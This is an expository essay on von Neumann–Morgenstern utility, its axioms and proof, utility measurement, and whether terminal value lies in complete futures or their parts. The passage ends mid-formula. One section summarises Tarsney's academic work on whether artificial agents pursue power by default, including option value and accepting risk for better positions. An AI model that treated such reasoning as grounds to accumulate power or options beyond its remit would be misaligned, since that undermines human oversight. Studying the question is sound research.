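# Von Neumann–Morgenstern Utility and Terminal Value in Preferences over Possible Futures

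## Outcomes, lotteries and the utility theorem

Von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility represents an agent's preferences with numbers, where an agent is anyone or anything that deliberates and chooses. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented it in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. If a person's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, each possible outcome can be given a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average, weighted by probability. Economists call this average expected utility.

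Most users of the theorem are economists who study insurance, finance or games, but it can also be read as a general account of valuing. On this reading, an agent ranks entire possible futures of the world. The ranking reflects everything the agent values for its own sake, and anything else matters only through its effect on how likely those futures are.

That reading relies on an old distinction between ends and means. A thing has terminal value for someone who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for someone who wants it because of what it makes more likely. Most people carry an umbrella only because it might rain and they want to stay dry. Staying dry may itself be a means to something else, such as comfort. Such chains presumably end, and whatever is wanted at the end has terminal value. A thing can also have both kinds of value, as a walk to work does for someone who enjoys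 walking.

### What the agent ranks

An outcome is what a choice or gamble finally yields. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) defines a lottery as an assignment of probabilities to a finite set of outcomes, where the probabilities are nonnegative and add up to one. A sure thing is also a lottery, with probability one on a single outcome.

Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. Suppose one ticket gives a 70% chance of a car and a 30% chance of cash, and another gives a 20% chance of the car, 30% of the cash and 50% of a holiday. If a machine hands out the first ticket with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, the chance of the car is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The same arithmetic gives 0.3 for the cash and 0.2 for the holiday, so the mixture is itself a lottery over the same three prizes.

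A preference ordering ranks outcomes or lotteries by which the agent would rather have. The probabilities are given as part of each lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be long-run frequencies. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where the agent has only her own degrees of belief.

### Why the sizes of utilities looked meaningless

The idea of averaging utilities is much older than the theorem. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that an extra coin is worth less to a person the richer he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives one of his examples, in which paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 or nothing can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* reports that most economists accepted this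 kind of theory, with reservations, from the 1870s to the 1910s, but then turned against it, and that it had few supporters by the early 1940s.

Vilfredo Pareto and the other "ordinalists" held that choices are the only secure basis for talk about utility, and choices seemed to reveal only an order of preference. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. We can assign tea, coffee and milk the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 0 and −8.

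Knowing only the order of the utilities hardly matters for choices among certain outcomes, but it isn't enough to compare gambles by their average utility, because an average depends on the sizes of the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble is an even chance between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another is an even chance between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. If the 5 is relabelled as 10, the four outcomes keep their order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

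Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to heat. People could once tell that one body felt warmer than another, but not by how much. A numerical scale came later, after physicists had studied how gases behave. Utility might become measurable in a similar way, they thought, if people were asked about gambles as well as sure things. Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then milk, and must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass with an equal chance of containing tea or milk. If he chooses the coffee, that is some reason to place coffee nearer to tea than to milk on his utility scale. We could not infer this from his ranking of the drinks alone. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already seen in 1926 that gambles could be used this way.

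### The conditions

Not every pattern of preference can be represented this way. Modern presentations usually list four conditions that preferences must meet, or five if lotteries within lotteries have a separate condition. The examples concern a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Offered a week in Bangkok or a ticket that might win a week in Cardiff, the traveller can always tell which she would rather have, or that she doesn't mind.
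- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, so she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the consolation prize, is just as good to her as Bangkok for certain.
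- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Since she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she prefers a 30% chance of Cardiff to a 30% chance of Bangkok when the other 70% is a week at home either way.
- Reduction of compound lotteries: only the final probabilities count. A trip that depends on two coins both landing heads is as good to her as the same trip at a straight 25% chance.

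The usual defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap until she held what she started with and had less money. Continuity sounds wrong to many people because they think they would never risk their lives for $10. But in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the same people would accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill. Philosophers and economists dispute completeness, continuity and, above all, independence.

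Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, points out that the independence condition does not appear explicitly in the 1944 book. It is implicit in the original axioms, which concern utilities rather than lotteries. Two options that the agent finds equally good are represented by the same letter, so swapping one for the other inside a gamble leaves the notation unchanged. Jacob Marschak, and then Israel Herstein and John Milnor, put the theorem into its present form in the early 1950s.

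### The theorem and how its proof goes

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences meet the five conditions if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery that yields outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, this is

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

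The uniqueness clause adds that any other function v with the same property has the form v = a·u + b, for some positive number a and some number b. Only the zero point and the unit can therefore be chosen freely.

The proof builds the function.

1. By completeness and transitivity the outcomes form a line from worst to best. Give the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. (If the agent is indifferent among all of them, give them all the same number and stop.)
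2. Consider lotteries between the best and the worst outcome only. A higher chance of the best is always better. An 80% chance and a 60% chance have 60% of the best and 20% of the worst in common. They differ in the remaining 20%, which goes to the best outcome in one and to the worst in the other, so independence decides the matter.
3. For each outcome in between, continuity supplies a lottery of this kind that the agent finds equally good, and by step 2 there is only one. Let the outcome's utility be the chance of the best outcome in that matching lottery.
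4. Now take any lottery whatever. Replace each of its outcomes with the matching lottery. By independence, each replacement leaves the agent indifferent. By reduction, the result is a plain lottery between best and worst, and its chance of the best outcome is the sum of each original probability times the utility of the outcome it goes with. But that sum is the expected utility.
5. So comparing two lotteries comes down to comparing two chances of the best outcome, and by step 2 the agent prefers the higher chance.

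To prove uniqueness, suppose the expected value of v also represents the same preferences, and outcome X matches a lottery that gives the best outcome with chance u(X) and the worst otherwise. Then v(X) must equal u(X)·v(best) + (1 − u(X))·v(worst), which is u(X) times a fixed positive number, plus a fixed number. The "only if" half of the theorem, that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets all five conditions, is routine to prove. Li has written out both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a program that checks every inference in a proof.

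What the proof shows, I should stress for the later argument, is thinner than it looks.

 It starts from preferences among gambles and ends with numbers that fit them, so whoever lacks the preferences lacks the numbers too.

### Measuring a utility

Step 3 also gives us a way to measure utility. We set the traveller's utility for Amsterdam at 0 and for Cardiff at 1, then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that wins Cardiff or else Amsterdam. She takes Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is 50%, and the ticket when it is 90%. Suppose she is indifferent at 75%. The ticket's expected utility is then 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so the utility of Bangkok is also 3/4. We can now calculate the expected utility of tickets she has never seen. A ticket with a 50% chance of Bangkok, 30% of Cardiff and 20% of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.675, which makes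 it a little worse than Bangkok for certain.

To assign a utility to an outcome better or worse than both fixed points, we put that outcome in the lottery and make one of the fixed points the certain option. If Cardiff for certain is as good to her as an even chance of Dublin or Amsterdam, then half the utility of Dublin equals 1, so Dublin gets 2. If Amsterdam for certain is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of a week in hospital, the week in hospital gets −3.

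*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that finding her utilities by assuming that she maximizes their average is not circular, because people measure anything they cannot observe directly in this way, and the method can fail. For example, no VNM utility function fits someone who ranks Bangkok between the other two cities but prefers it to every ticket, however good the odds.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, still three quarters of the way up. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are arbitrary in the same way. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call the warmer day twice as warm. It also makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another because their VNM utilities are 4 and 2. Comparisons between differences in utility, however, stay the same when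 the scale changes.

The umbrella example shows how changing the utilities can and cannot affect a choice. The chance of rain is 0.6. The walker can take the umbrella and be dry but encumbered whatever the weather, or leave it and be wet if it rains and dry and free if it doesn't. The top and bottom rows of utilities below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The middle row is the top row with each utility multiplied by 3 and then increased by 7.

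| Utilities | Wet | Dry, encumbered | Dry, free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| New zero and unit | 7 | 22 | 37 | 22 | 19 |
| Same order, other gaps | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant changes every average in the same way, so the walker still takes the umbrella. The utilities in the bottom row keep the outcomes in the same order but reverse the choice, so they describe a walker with different preferences. For the walker in the top row, being dry but encumbered is as good as a 1/2 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. For the walker in the bottom row, it is as good as a 1/3 chance. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 40% chance of the best outcome, so the first walker takes the umbrella and the second leaves it.

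### What the theorem leaves open

Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and the word still suggests this. VNM utility comes from preferences, whatever they are about. A father may prefer dying to letting his child die. The outcome in which he dies then has the higher VNM utility for him, though on most accounts of welfare he is not better off in it. VNM utilities also cannot be compared between people. Two travellers might have the same preferences over all holidays and lottery tickets for them, even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

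Whether the numbers measure how strongly one person prefers one thing to another is a harder question. The man who took coffee over the 50–50 glass may simply dislike risk, so his choice doesn't establish that the gap between coffee and milk is the larger one. Mongin reports that economists argued over this in the 1950s and that most came to reject the reading of VNM utilities as strengths of preference. Measuring those strengths requires a further assumption, that comparisons between them are meaningful, and produces a separate scale. The five conditions don't guarantee that this scale agrees with the VNM one. John Harsanyi, who used VNM utilities in his defence of utilitarianism, was a prominent dissenter. The majority's objection seems right as far as the mathematics goes, so anyone who wants to read VNM numbers as amounts of value has to add a premise that justifies doing so.

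The theorem also doesn't specify what an agent should want, so a saint and a torturer can both meet all five conditions. The philosopher John Broome applies the same mathematics to objective value instead of personal preference, using the numbers to represent which outcomes are objectively better.

Theorists disagree about whether utility causes preference or only summarizes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Read literally, this definition makes it empty to explain a choice by its higher utility, much as a football team does not win its matches because it is top of the table. Buchak's *Decision Theory* separates two questions: whether preferences define utility or merely help us discover it, and whether utility corresponds to anything psychologically real, such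 as strength of desire. Answering one does not settle the other. Functionalists, for example, hold that utility is real but also partly defined by its role in preference. Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015) finds that philosophers typically take utilities to be psychologically real, while economists tend to treat them as mere representations of preference.

We cannot use the theorem to decide between them, because other representations fit the same preferences. If we replace every utility u with 2 to the power u, and combine the new numbers by a weighted product instead of a weighted average, the ranking of lotteries stays the same. We therefore could not tell from any choice which calculation, if either, goes on in the agent's head.

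The mathematics requires a set of outcomes, but these can be anything, such as a banana, a million dollars or death. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind imagined future events, and to avoid complications about time they proposed placing them all at one standard moment, preferably in the immediate future. This works for simple outcomes such as getting a glass of tea. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets a stricter standard, on which the bearers of basic utility must settle everything the agent ultimately cares about. A sum of money meets this standard for someone who cares only about money, but someone who cares about her children, about strangers and about what happens after her death needs outcomes that are complete futures, meaning possible ways for the whole world to go from now on, in every respect she cares about.

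How much the description of an outcome includes also determines what counts as an end. In expected utility theory, outcomes are the objects of non-instrumental preference, and acts matter for the outcomes they lead to. In the umbrella table, "dry" is an outcome, so staying dry is an end. If each outcome also included the walker's upcoming job interview, staying dry might turn out to be another means.

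## The view that terminal value belongs to complete futures

Staying dry seemed to be an end until we considered the walker's job interview, which made it look like a means. The interview may be a means too. She may want the job for the salary, the salary for a house, and the house for the children she hopes to have. One way to end this regress is to include everything that will ever matter to her in the outcome, so that there is nothing further for the outcome to be a means to. On this view, only complete futures have terminal value. Staying dry, the job and the house matter because they make some complete futures more likely than others.

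In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the machinery behind this view in about its simplest form. He thought people plan well but talk about planning badly. Someone about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate puts the car keys down at once on hearing that an earthquake has destroyed the store's supply. But English uses "want" both for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin, and in philosophical arguments people lose track of which kind of wanting they mean.

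### Utility for outcomes, expected utility for actions

Yudkowsky's decision system has four elements. The first two are a list of outcomes (the sister lives or dies) and a list of actions (give her penicillin for her pneumonia, or don't). A utility function gives each outcome a number, here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. A conditional probability function gives the chance of each outcome under each action. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. The system computes an expected utility of 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it, and picks the action with the higher expected utility.

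Outcomes have utility, and actions have expected utility. Yudkowsky compares the two to data types in a programming language that never converts one type into another. Even though both are real numbers, using an expected utility where a utility belongs is then a "type error", the kind of mistake that stops a program from running.

The comparison slightly overstates what the mathematics supports. In the VNM theorem a sure thing is also a lottery, and the traveller's utility for Bangkok was defined as the expected utility of a ticket, so the two quantities share a scale. But they have different sources. The agent brings the utilities to the problem, and the expected utilities follow once she adds her beliefs about what leads to what. If she came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the expected utility of 0.9 would change, but the utilities of 1 and 0 would not.

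### The sister and the black hole

Before turning to the formalism, Yudkowsky tries to define the distinction in plain English. He suggests that instrumental values are desirable only on condition of their expected consequences, while terminal values are desirable unconditionally. As a counterexample, he says that if giving his sister penicillin would save her life but cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would cry for a while, but he would not give it to her. Her life therefore seems desirable only on a condition. Yet it would be odd to conclude that he wants her alive merely because he expects no black hole.

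In the formalism, actions lead to outcomes but outcomes never lead to other outcomes, so the problem doesn't arise. "She recovers and then a black hole swallows the Earth" is one outcome and "she recovers and the Earth carries on" is another, each with its own utility.

Suppose the future in which she recovers and the Earth carries on has a utility of 1, the future in which she dies and the Earth carries on has 0, and any future with the black hole has −1,000,000. The utility of "my sister lives" then depends on how likely her recovery is to bring on the black hole. If there is no risk, the utility is 1. If the risk is one in a million, it is 0.999999 − 1, which is slightly below zero, so her recovery is no longer worth having.

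The same reasoning applies to anything that has later consequences. A cure for pneumonia or a century of peace could also lead to something dreadful. The value of each is therefore an average over the futures that might follow it, and this average changes with the agent's beliefs about which will. Nothing follows a complete future, so its value cannot depend on what the agent expects to come of it. If terminal value is value that does not depend on further consequences, complete futures are the only kind of thing whose value is certain to be terminal.

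This is the central argument for the view, and it depends heavily on that definition. Someone could reply that the sister's life is good in itself even when a black hole outweighs it, in which case parts of a future would have terminal value. Yudkowsky leaves room for this reply later in the essay, where he describes a terminal value as one term, and therefore one part, of the utility function over the total outcome.

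### Working a decision tree backwards

Yudkowsky points out that instrumental values disappear from the formalism once outcomes include everything. If someone throws a rock to knock an apple off a branch, the throw is the action and the apple on the ground is the outcome. The rock's flight and the snapping of the stalk appear only in the probability that the throw works.

Instrumental values come back when the agent calculates how likely an action is to lead to a given future, because she needs a model of how events lead to other events. If getting into the car regularly leads to the supermarket, where she can buy chocolate, and it doesn't matter how she gets in, she can plan how to get in without thinking about the chocolate. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as only this kind of shortcut, which a planner should drop when the regularity fails. Someone who wants to drive to the shop would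 not get into the car by ripping its door off with a steam shovel. An agent also doesn't need a terminal value for every useful thing. One that cared only about spreading its genes would still eat, because it would foresee the consequences of starving.

A small decision tree shows how events get their value from futures. Suppose the penicillin is at a pharmacy, and the sick woman's brother must decide whether to drive there. The pharmacy is open with probability 0.8. He works backward from the end points of the tree to his current choice.

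1. Recovery has utility 1 and death has utility 0.
2. If he has the drug, he can give it, for an expected utility of 0.9, or withhold it, for 0.3. He would give it, so reaching an open pharmacy is worth 0.9. Reaching a closed one is worth 0.3.
3. Driving is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.
4. Staying at home is worth 0.30, so he drives.

Having the drug adds 0.6 to his sister's chance of recovery, and driving adds 0.48, which is 0.8 times 0.6. If he learns that the infection is resistant to penicillin, her chance is 0.3 with or without the drug, so neither the drug nor the drive adds anything, though he still wants the same things for their own sake. With an even chance of resistance, the drug would add 0.3 and the drive 0.24.

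Adding these values up would be a mistake. The drive at 0.48, the drug at 0.6 and the recovery at 1 come to 2.08, more than twice the utility of the best possible outcome. Adding them counts one recovery three times, just as adding the prices of the wheat, the flour and the bread would overvalue a loaf.

Each end point in this tree covers a huge number of complete futures. The utility of 1 for "she recovers" is the average utility of the futures in which she recovers. This is harmless as long as that average is the same however she came to recover. If the road were icy, her brother would have died on the way in some of the futures where she recovers after a drive, and the tree would need separate end points for those futures.

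### A formula for instrumental value

The subtractions in the example follow a general pattern. Let E be an event or action, F the alternative to it, and P(O|E) the probability of the complete future O given E. The instrumental value of E rather than F is

EU(E) − EU(F) = Σ [P(O|E) − P(O|F)] × u(O),

where the sum runs over all the complete futures. Every u(O) is a terminal value. The beliefs are all in the square brackets.

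*VNM expected utility theory*, a post by the user Academian on the forum LessWrong, points out that the arbitrary zero point of the utility scale cancels in the subtraction. But the result does depend on F. Penicillin is worth 0.6 compared with no treatment, 0.1 compared with an antibiotic that gives a 0.8 chance of recovery, and −0.05 compared with one that gives a 0.95 chance. So penicillin has no definite worth until someone names the alternative, although people usually have one in mind, often doing nothing.

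The probabilities must reflect what E would bring about, not merely what E is a sign of. People in hospital beds die more often than people at home, but that is no reason to avoid hospital when ill. The formula also measures the whole difference E makes. If someone enjoys her walk to work, the utilities of the futures that contain the walk already include that enjoyment, so the result does not separate it from the benefit of arriving.

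### What it is worth to keep options open

People often pay extra for a refundable ticket or keep a second job offer open so that they can decide later. If only complete futures have terminal value, an unused option must get its value from the futures it might lead to.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works this out for decision trees in general. He asks what we can predict about AI systems whose goals we don't know, but his framework applies to any agent that maximizes expected utility. An agent's final goals are her ranking of outcomes. Her instrumental goals are her preferences among subtrees, where a subtree is everything that can still happen from some point in the tree onwards. Each plan she could follow from that point gives her a lottery over outcomes, and the subtree is worth as much to her as the best of those lotteries. In the brother's tree,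 an open pharmacy is worth 0.9 because it lets him give the drug, and the option of withholding the drug doesn't lower that value.

Now suppose the pneumonia comes from one of two equally likely strains. Penicillin gives a 0.9 chance of recovery from strain A and 0.3 from strain B. A second drug gives a 0.3 chance of recovery from strain A and 0.8 from strain B. The sister can take only one of the drugs. A free and instant test would identify the strain.

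| What the brother has | Chance of recovery under his best plan |
|---|---|
| Penicillin | 0.60 |
| Penicillin and the test | 0.60 |
| Both drugs | 0.60 |
| Both drugs and the test | 0.85 |

If he has only penicillin, the test cannot improve his choice. If he has both drugs but no test, he still gives penicillin. The second drug and the test are therefore each worth nothing without the other, but together they add 0.25. Tarsney shows that an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a better position, and here we can calculate how much. If the test killed the patient with probability p, having both drugs and the test would be worth 0.85 × (1 − p). This is more than the 0.60 from penicillin alone as long as p is below about 29%.

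Extra options never make such an agent's position worse, because she can ignore them. Free information never harms her either, a result associated with the statistician I. J. Good. She can still do whatever she would have done without it.

Tarsney then asks how far these conclusions hold for an agent whose goals are unknown. He draws her utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance and excluding no pattern of utilities except complete indifference. If one subtree contains all the lotteries of another and some more, she is more likely to choose the larger one, but not certain to, because she may not want the extra lotteries.

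She is practically certain to choose the larger set if it extends the smaller one in every direction. The larger set then has room around the smaller set's best lottery, so she can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and get a better lottery that only the larger set contains.

Counting options without regard to what they are is less reliable. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up in a decision tree gives a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, 1/3 of the second and 1/6 of the third. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Down has more options, but anyone who prefers the first outcome to the second should go up, and a random agent is as likely to have that preference as the opposite one.

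He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by how much they let an agent do can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In another, she can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If she finds one outcome terrible (utility 0) and the rest fine (utility 1), her expected utility is 1 from ruling out the terrible outcome and 5/6 from raising the chance of a good one. If she wants only one outcome (utility 1, with 0 for the others), her expected utility is 1/3 from ruling out another outcome and 1/2 from raising the chance of the one she wants. As the view predicts, flexibility has no fixed worth of its own, because which position offers the better options depends on how the agent ranks the outcomes.

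These results assume an agent who is certain that her utilities won't change and that she will keep maximizing them. People are often right to doubt this about themselves. A smoker trying to quit may pay to have no cigarettes in the house. Having the option to smoke is harmful for her, as we can see by working backwards through a decision tree from what she would actually do if she had cigarettes.

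### Why rank whole futures

Part of the case for assigning terminal value to complete futures comes from how people choose. A client choosing between two designs for a building may find one cheaper and the other more beautiful and safer in a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls rankings by a single aspect partial preferences, and the ranking all things considered a total preference. Only the total preference settles which design the client chooses. The entry also reports a 1986 result by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause that no rule for combining rankings by aspect can satisfy four plausible conditions and always yield a complete and transitive total ranking. A defender of this view can take the result as a reason to start from the total ranking, though not a decisive one. The total ranking presumably comes from somewhere, and the result covers only methods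 that ignore how much better one option is than another on each aspect.

Preferences between smaller things are often ambiguous, and a ranking of complete alternatives also gives them a clear meaning. Someone who prefers a dog to a cat may mean that she prefers a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would rather have both animals than the cat alone. Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square table that is much the same in other respects, not that every round table is better than every square one.

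Logicians have generalized this by first choosing which pairs of complete alternatives to compare, such as pairs that differ only in the shape of the table. One feature is then at least as good as another if, in every pair, the alternative with the first feature is at least as good as the alternative with the second. Preferences between features therefore follow from the ranking of complete alternatives, once the pairs are chosen.

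Leaving anything out of the outcomes also carries a risk. Suppose two futures are alike in every respect on the agent's list, but she would prefer one of them because of something the list omits. A utility function defined on the list must give both the same number, so she could pay for a trivial improvement in a listed item and end up with the future she likes less. For example, if a drug saves the sister's life but leaves her blind, the outcome "she lives" does not distinguish it from a drug that saves her without that effect. Complete futures avoid this risk because, by definition, they leave nothing out.

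The last reason concerns disagreement. If two people have the same utilities for complete futures and the same probabilities, they must give every action the same expected utility. Any dispute between people who agree on the utilities is therefore a dispute about facts. In Yudkowsky's example of gun control, both sides think crime is bad, but one expects a ban to reduce it and the other expects a ban to increase it. He complains that each side in such arguments decides that the other side must be sociopaths. By contrast, he doubts that arguments over female circumcision are about how best to achieve a shared goal of treating women fairly.

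In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of dispute one is in. An opponent of the ban may also value freedom, either for its own sake or for what it leads to, and may not know which. Yudkowsky calls the attempt to find out "cognitive archaeology" and expects it to often go wrong. An account that placed value in parts of a future could also separate facts from ends, so this reason supports the division between utility and probability more than it supports placing value in complete futures.

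### The ranking need not be selfish

An agent who maximizes her own expected utility is not necessarily looking after herself. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who holds that a mother cares only about her own state of mind, and helps her son because believing that he is well makes her happy. If she dies pushing him out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must still have attached more importance to that choice than to the others.

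This is the type error again. The first claim, that the mother ranks futures only by what they are like for her, is about utilities. If it is true, she should be indifferent between a future in which her son is alive and one in which he is dead and she never finds out, but few mothers are. The second claim is only that her action had the highest expected utility for her, which is true of every choice any such agent makes, whatever the agent cares about.

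Yudkowsky also explains why the slide is so easy. To save her son, the mother has to imagine him alive, which happens in her head, but what she imagines is a living boy. If her actions steer the world towards futures in which he lives, she is pursuing his life, just as a cook following a recipe is making a cake and not another recipe.

The LessWrong post argues that, for the same reason, it makes no sense to measure someone's altruism by how much VNM utility she gives up for others. If she prefers the future in which she makes the sacrifice, that future has higher utility for her, even though she gives up some of her own welfare. This doesn't prove that people are unselfish, since the VNM conditions allow both selfish and unselfish preferences.

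### Nobody can survey complete futures

An obvious objection is that people can't do any of this. The economist Herbert Simon raised a version of it in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). He said that expected utility theory had greatly clarified the problem of choice under uncertainty, but that it neither described how people behave nor, in most cases, gave advice that people or computers could use, given their limited powers of calculation. Even without chance events, ten successive choices with ten options each make ten billion plans. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his own theory outside what he termed a small world.

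Simon wrote that practical decision makers cope either by simplifying the problem until they can calculate the best option or by keeping more realistic detail and settling for an option that is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia connects his work with the proposal that people rank smaller alternatives, which cover only the aspects they are considering.

Defenders of complete futures can accept all of this. Yudkowsky's system is meant as a standard, and he says it is not an efficient way to compute decisions. A standard can be correct even if nobody can fully apply it. In chess, for example, nobody can trace a game from the opening to every possible end, so players use rules of thumb, such as that a queen is worth about nine pawns. This rule is useful because it tends to lead to wins, and a good player gives up the queen when that leads to checkmate. Rankings of smaller alternatives would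 also be rules of thumb, good enough when they lead to roughly the same choices as a ranking of complete futures.

The standard also applies to time spent thinking, because that time is part of the future. If the brother spends all night perfecting his decision tree while his sister gets worse, he has chosen badly. But he could also deliberate about how long to think, and at some point he has to stop without having calculated that he should. We can use the theory to evaluate when he stopped, but he cannot use it to guide every step of deciding to stop.

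The reply therefore seems to answer the complaint that the theory is unusable, but it is less successful against the suspicion that the standard doesn't exist. The rules of chess determine a correct evaluation of each position, even if nobody knows it. Nothing so definite determines how a person ranks two futures of the world that she has never imagined, and the VNM theorem doesn't help, because it starts from preferences she already has. A defender might say that she is disposed to prefer one future, and would do so if someone described both in enough detail. That is plausible for many pairs of futures, but the view needs it to be true of every pair she might have to choose between, which is much harder to believe.

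## The view that terminal value belongs to parts of a future

If people prefer one unimagined future to another, the preference presumably comes from something simpler that they already have. The brother in the pneumonia example has never compared two complete histories of the world, but he wants his sister to live. Someone who thinks that terminal value belongs to parts of a future would start from desires like his, and would say that particular events, experiences and features are good or bad in themselves and that a future is good because of what it contains.

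A reference entry on LessWrong explains this view by describing reality as a huge web of events linked by cause and effect. Terminal value is usually local, meaning that we can judge it by looking at a single event. A few goods involve more than one event, as keeping a promise also involves having made it. We judge these by the history up to some point, and nothing that happens later changes how good they are. Instrumental value is nonlocal, because it depends on what comes later or on what the agent expects to come later.

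On this account, the sister's recovery has value even in a future with the black hole. Suppose her recovery adds 1 to the utility of a future and the black hole subtracts 1,000,000. A future with both has a utility of −999,999, so her brother still shouldn't give her the drug. But if the Earth is doomed, the future is very slightly better if she recovers before it is destroyed than if she doesn't. An agent who ranks complete futures may agree, but may also regard all futures with the black hole as equally bad.

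### Imagining a thing on its own

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a way to find the parts that matter. We imagine that a thing exists by itself and ask whether its existence would still be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes this as imagining a universe that contains nothing else. Mere means fail the test because there is nothing for them to lead to. Moore thought that freedom fails it, even if nothing very good can exist in our world without freedom. Personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things pass, and he considered them by far the most valuable things we know. Moore was asking what is good, not what anyone prefers, but a person could sort her own wants in the same way.

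Moore's test is stricter than the local definition, because it cuts a thing off from its past as well as its future. The pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation would be just an ordinary old pen if it existed alone in a universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen may be good for its own sake because of its history. Christine Korsgaard similarly thinks that beautifully enamelled frying pans are good for their own sakes because of their role in our lives. If either is right, the test misses some things that are good for their own sakes. The local definition can accommodate the pen more easily than the frying pans, because the pen's history is over and the pans are still in use.

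### Adding up the parts

The simplest way to rank futures by the value of their parts is to add up those values. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone looking for a flat. For simplicity, we can assume that she ultimately cares only about the flat's size, location and cost, so these three features determine how good a future is for her.

| Feature | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
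| Size | small, −1 | large, +3 |
| Location | central, +2 | suburban, −2 |
| Monthly cost | £800, −3 | £600, −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

She should take flat B. But suppose she adds two more lines to the table, for a short commute and for getting up later, each worth 1 to flat A and −1 to flat B. Flat A rises to 0 and flat B falls to −2, so she now chooses flat A. Her mistake is to count the commute twice, since it was already part of what made the central location good. So the features on the list have to be independent in some sense. That sense can't be statistical independence, because central flats usually cost more and this correlation doesn't make the sum wrong.

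The relevant sense is separability, which can be weak or strong. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two lists that differ in one feature never depends on the features they share. For example, if the tenant would rather pay £400 than £500 for one flat, she would rather pay £400 than £500 for any flat, whatever its size and location. Preferences are strongly separable if the same holds for lists that differ in any number of features.

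Suppose she prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 square metres when both cost £500 a month, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. Weak separability allows this, because the two flats differ in both size and location. Strong separability forbids it, because her preference between the flats depends on a cost they share.

No sum could produce that pattern. The cost adds the same number to both flats in a pair, so it cancels. Additive preferences are therefore always strongly separable. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved the more surprising converse. If preferences over lists of features are complete and transitive, and at least three features matter, then they have an additive representation exactly when they are strongly separable. An additive representation is a function V for each feature such that the total

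U(A₁, …, Aₙ) = V₁(A₁) + … + Vₙ(Aₙ)

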